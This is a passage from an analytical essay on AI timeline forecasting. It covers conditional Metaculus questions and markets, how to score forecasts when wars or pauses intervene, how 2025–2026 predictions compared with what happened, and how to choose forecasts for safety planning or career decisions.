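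The two forecasts should also have been made at about the same time. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much earlier, so comparing those dates with the spring figure from Metaculus would partly measure what happened in AI between the two forecasts.

### Asking for two dates

Converting a forecast requires an estimate of how much each shock would change the date. The most direct way to get one is to ask for the date if the shock happens and the date if it doesn't, which Metaculus calls a conditional pair. Williams explains that two people can give the same forecasts for two events and still have very different ideas of how the events are related, and a conditional pair shows this difference.

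Metaculus has asked at least one pair of conditional questions about the date of AGI. It asked when AGI would arrive if three AI laboratories constrained their models' capabilities before 2026, and when if they did not. The median forecast was 16 May 2030 with the constraints and 15 April 2028 without them, a difference of 25 months.

Only 15 people answered, and they evidently expected AGI much sooner than most users. A group's overall median has to lie between its medians for the two cases, but in October 2025 the main AGI question, with about 1,800 forecasters, had a median of October 2033, more than three years after the later of the two dates. The 15 forecasters' 25 months may therefore not represent anyone else's view.

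The laboratories did not constrain capabilities in time, so Metaculus annulled the May 2030 forecast, which was conditional on their doing so, and it will never be scored. The same thing happened to one of a pair of forecasts about pausing the training of a language model because it had a dangerous capability. Metaculus users gave a 3% chance of a pause if a model passed a test of autonomous replication before 2025, and 1% if none did. No model passed, so only the 1% forecast received a score.

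A pair of conditional forecasts can also stop being updated long before the AI arrives. Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* linked the date of weakly general AI to whether China would have a frontier laboratory before 2026. Users could no longer update the conditional forecasts once the China question closed.

In conditional prediction markets, traders bet money on what will happen if a condition is met. A trader might buy a share that pays $1 if human-level AI arrives by 2035, but if there is no war over Taiwan, the market cancels the bet and refunds the price. Since the trader gains or loses money only if there is a war, the price should settle near the probability of human-level AI by 2035 given a war.

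The refund is also why few people trade. If a trader is sure that the price is ten cents too low, but war has a 5% chance, the expected profit is half a cent a share, and the money may be tied up for years. Manifold's play-money market on whether a Taiwan war would shorten timelines has this problem, and its creator has not settled how to measure timelines if the war comes late. A market on an AI treaty would have the same problem, since 110 Metaculus users put the chance that America and China sign one before 2030 to limit AGI at 5%.

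Forecasts that depend on a vague trigger are hard to use, even when many people make them. A laboratory could "constrain capabilities" by cancelling its next training run or by adding a paragraph to its safety policy, so the estimated delay averages over whatever events the forecasters imagined.

### When a shock is also a clue

A conditional forecast reflects both the effects of a shock and what we would learn about AI if it happened. Changing the condition can double the forecast probability. Metaculus reported a 30% chance that the United States restricts computing capacity before 2050 if machines match human intelligence by 2040, and a 15% chance if they don't.

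Suppose the chance of matching human intelligence by 2040 is 50%. Among futures with restrictions, the share in which machines match humans by 2040 is then

(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 67%.

The probability of reaching the milestone is 45% among futures without restrictions, which is lower than among futures with them. This is more likely to be because powerful AI provokes restrictions than because restricting compute speeds AI up. Many of the restrictions could also come in the 2040s, too late to delay the milestone.

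A better trigger includes the cause of the shock, such as an invasion of Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. Specifying how capable AI is when the shock begins also helps, because forecasters then can't treat the shock as evidence about AI's capabilities.

Expert panels can handle these details better than markets. An organiser can tell forecasters to imagine the shock as imposed from outside, and can pay them for careful answers about events that will probably never happen. For a project with the Future of Life Institute, Metaculus asked professional forecasters and subject experts to make forecasts for four possible states of the world in 2030. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find which future events would most change their minds about AI risk. The interviews produced 75 questions, and the researchers assessed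 how informative an answer to each would be. The same method could identify the few shocks worth detailed questions about AI timelines.

Panels have no market price to correct them, but an organiser can check whether each person's answers are consistent. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of a chip cut-off, a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2032 if the cut-off happens, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of human-level AI by 2032 must then be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 60%, or 58%. If the expert separately puts that overall chance at 45%, they probably had some other shock in mind.

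### Scoring and excuses

A forecast that assumed no disruption shouldn't be marked wrong because a war delayed AI, but the years before the war still provide evidence about it. Suppose a war begins after four years without human-level AI. Ada's hazard rate of 10% a year implied a 67% chance of four such years, while a rival's rate of 50% a year implied only 14%. Ada should therefore get the better score, though neither forecast can be scored on what would have happened without the war. This early evidence is much stronger if forecasters also make intermediate predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise one with milestones would have been better.

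The danger is that forecasters will call every setback a disruption. If a forecaster can excuse a missed date by pointing to a bad quarter for AI shares, a new state law and a shortage of memory chips, no outcome would count against the forecast. The remedy is to fix the excuses when publishing the date:

- List the excusing events with measurable thresholds, such as a 30% fall in chip output for six months, and name someone else to judge whether they have happened. Nobody can add an event later.
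- Limit how much delay each event excuses. A one-year blockade might excuse two years of lateness, but not ten.
- Allow excuses in one direction only. If a war comes and AI still arrives earlier than forecast, the forecaster was too slow.
- Publish the chance of each event, and score that too. A forecaster who gave war 5% loses more points when it comes than one who gave it 30%, so leaving war out of the date doesn't remove the need to think about it.

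Strict thresholds will sometimes be unfair, because a 29% fall in chip output does nearly as much damage as a 30% fall. But it would be worse to let forecasters decide afterwards whether a disruption excuses a wrong forecast.

Forecasts can also be scored with no allowance for disruption. In August 2026 William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that AI would bring explosive growth. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak in about a year. The terms cover close calls, inflation and the possibility that official statistics start to count AI systems as people, but they make no exception for a war, a crash or a pause. If one of these prevents the growth, Moll and Ho win.

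The bet is therefore about what will actually happen, and its 4 to 1 odds correspond to a 20% chance. Someone who agreed with that figure, and thought a disruption had a 25% chance of preventing the growth, would put the chance at 27% if no disruption were possible (20% ÷ 0.75). The one special case works against MacAskill's side, because the terms measure growth from the previous peak and so don't count a rebound from a recession. After a 10% fall, output would have to rise 28% from its low point.

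### The record of 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts are a useful test because many of them had deadlines that have now passed, or results that arrived early. Todd compared his own and other people's with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
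| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Disruptions can't explain any of these misses, because progress was faster than forecast in every case. Allowing for shocks that never came can't explain much either. Few people would have added more than a year to an 18-month forecast to allow for possible wars and crashes, but FrontierMath scores were more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast. Todd gives technical reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

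*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Such estimates depend on how the predictions are combined. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had estimated about 65% by averaging categories of prediction, but giving every prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

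Progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace adds up to a shortfall of two to five months over the 16 months between the scenario's publication and the August estimate. Several shocks occurred in that time, including American tariffs, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the government's interference with model releases. Even if they caused the whole shortfall, which nobody has shown, it would still be shorter than the one-year delay that counts as a disruption here. Part of the shortfall came from a correction to the scenario's starting point, because the AI Futures Project now thinks AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than it had assumed.

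In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and puts enormous effort into acquiring compute by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project sees no sign that this has happened. In this case the scenario included too much disruption, in the form of a government programme that was supposed to speed up Chinese AI.

By November, at least one measure had overtaken the scenario. AI's contribution to the speed of research had been among the measures furthest behind in August, but METR's estimate for Anthropic later put it five months ahead. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given under a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar surprise. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on programming tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tests,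 but it was about twenty times as long.

Bold public predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and marked four as missed, all because their dates were too early. One was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest claims, and five is a tiny sample, so these results don't contradict Todd's finding about forecasting panels. Disruption doesn't explain the misses. Only one of the four, the prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, had a global shock before its deadline, and radiologists were nowhere near obsolete when Covid-19 began.

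No disruption occurred, so the record is a fair test of forecasts that assumed none. Most of those forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. The record provides almost no evidence about how well anyone predicts disruptions or the delays they cause.

### Updating

When a shock happens, its probability becomes 100%, and the forecaster can replace the assumed delay with an estimate based on the actual damage. The overall date moves later, but the undisrupted date should stay the same unless the shock also revealed something about the technology. If a blockade begins and the forecaster makes both dates two years later, anyone who then converts the undisrupted forecast into an overall one will count the blockade's delay twice.

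A shock that doesn't happen also changes the forecast. In January 2027, Ada's median was late 2033, and Ben's was September 2035 because he included a 30% chance of an immediate war. If a year passes with no war and no human-level AI, Ben can rule out that war, since it could only have started immediately, and both medians become late 2034. Ada's has moved a year later and Ben's about nine months earlier, although neither has changed their mind about AI.

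Most dangers fade more slowly, because a year of peace doesn't rule out war in the next. If a forecaster thinks the hazard rate of war is equally likely to be 2% or 10% a year, five years of peace should lower the average from 6% to 5.2%, not to near zero.

As the milestone gets closer, a forecaster should allow less for outside shocks such as war and more for a deliberate slowdown. Forecasts may add to the pressure to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Paul Christiano responded to METR's November evidence by predicting very rapid progress and calling for a pause. A forecaster who moves the date expected without disruption earlier because of such evidence should therefore reconsider the chance of a slowdown at the same time.

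Updating forecasts consistently is easier with rules written beforehand. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI independently completing several-week software projects or automating more than half of AI research. A forecaster could add triggers for shocks, such as a month without chip exports from Taiwan.

### Matching the forecast to the decision

People who set deadlines for AI safety work should generally use the undisrupted forecast. A safety team can't count on a war or a recession to give it more time, and being late could be far worse than being early. The team should also look at the early end of the distribution. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 10th percentiles were January and June 2027, so they nearly agreed on the date by which a cautious team should be ready.

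The main objection to planning for the earliest date is that it favours quick fixes over research that takes five years, and that research may matter most if a slowdown comes. A safety team could reasonably keep some long projects for that case. The undisrupted forecast can also be too late for setting a deadline if it excludes shocks that speed AI up, so a forecast used this way should exclude only the shocks that cause delay.

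For a long investment or a career, the overall forecast is the natural choice, because the outcome depends on when AI actually arrives. Suppose a five-year training course is worthwhile only if the student finishes before human-level AI arrives. The chance of finishing in time is 61% on Ada's forecast and 72% on Ben's, because Ben assumes that a war would prevent AI from arriving during those five years.

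But the delayed futures differ from the others in more than the date. If the war also made the training worthless, Ben's chance of benefiting would be only 42%, lower than Ada's. Similarly, an investor in data centres gains nothing from extra time if it comes from a crash that bankrupts their customers. Anyone using an overall forecast for a large decision should therefore split it into its main futures and estimate what the plan would be worth in each.

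Governments and AI companies can cause or prevent some disruptions themselves, and Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers can't learn from a probability alone whether their own actions would change it. A government considering a pause needs one forecast with the pause and one without. But the forecast with the pause will rest on little evidence, since no government has yet tried pausing.
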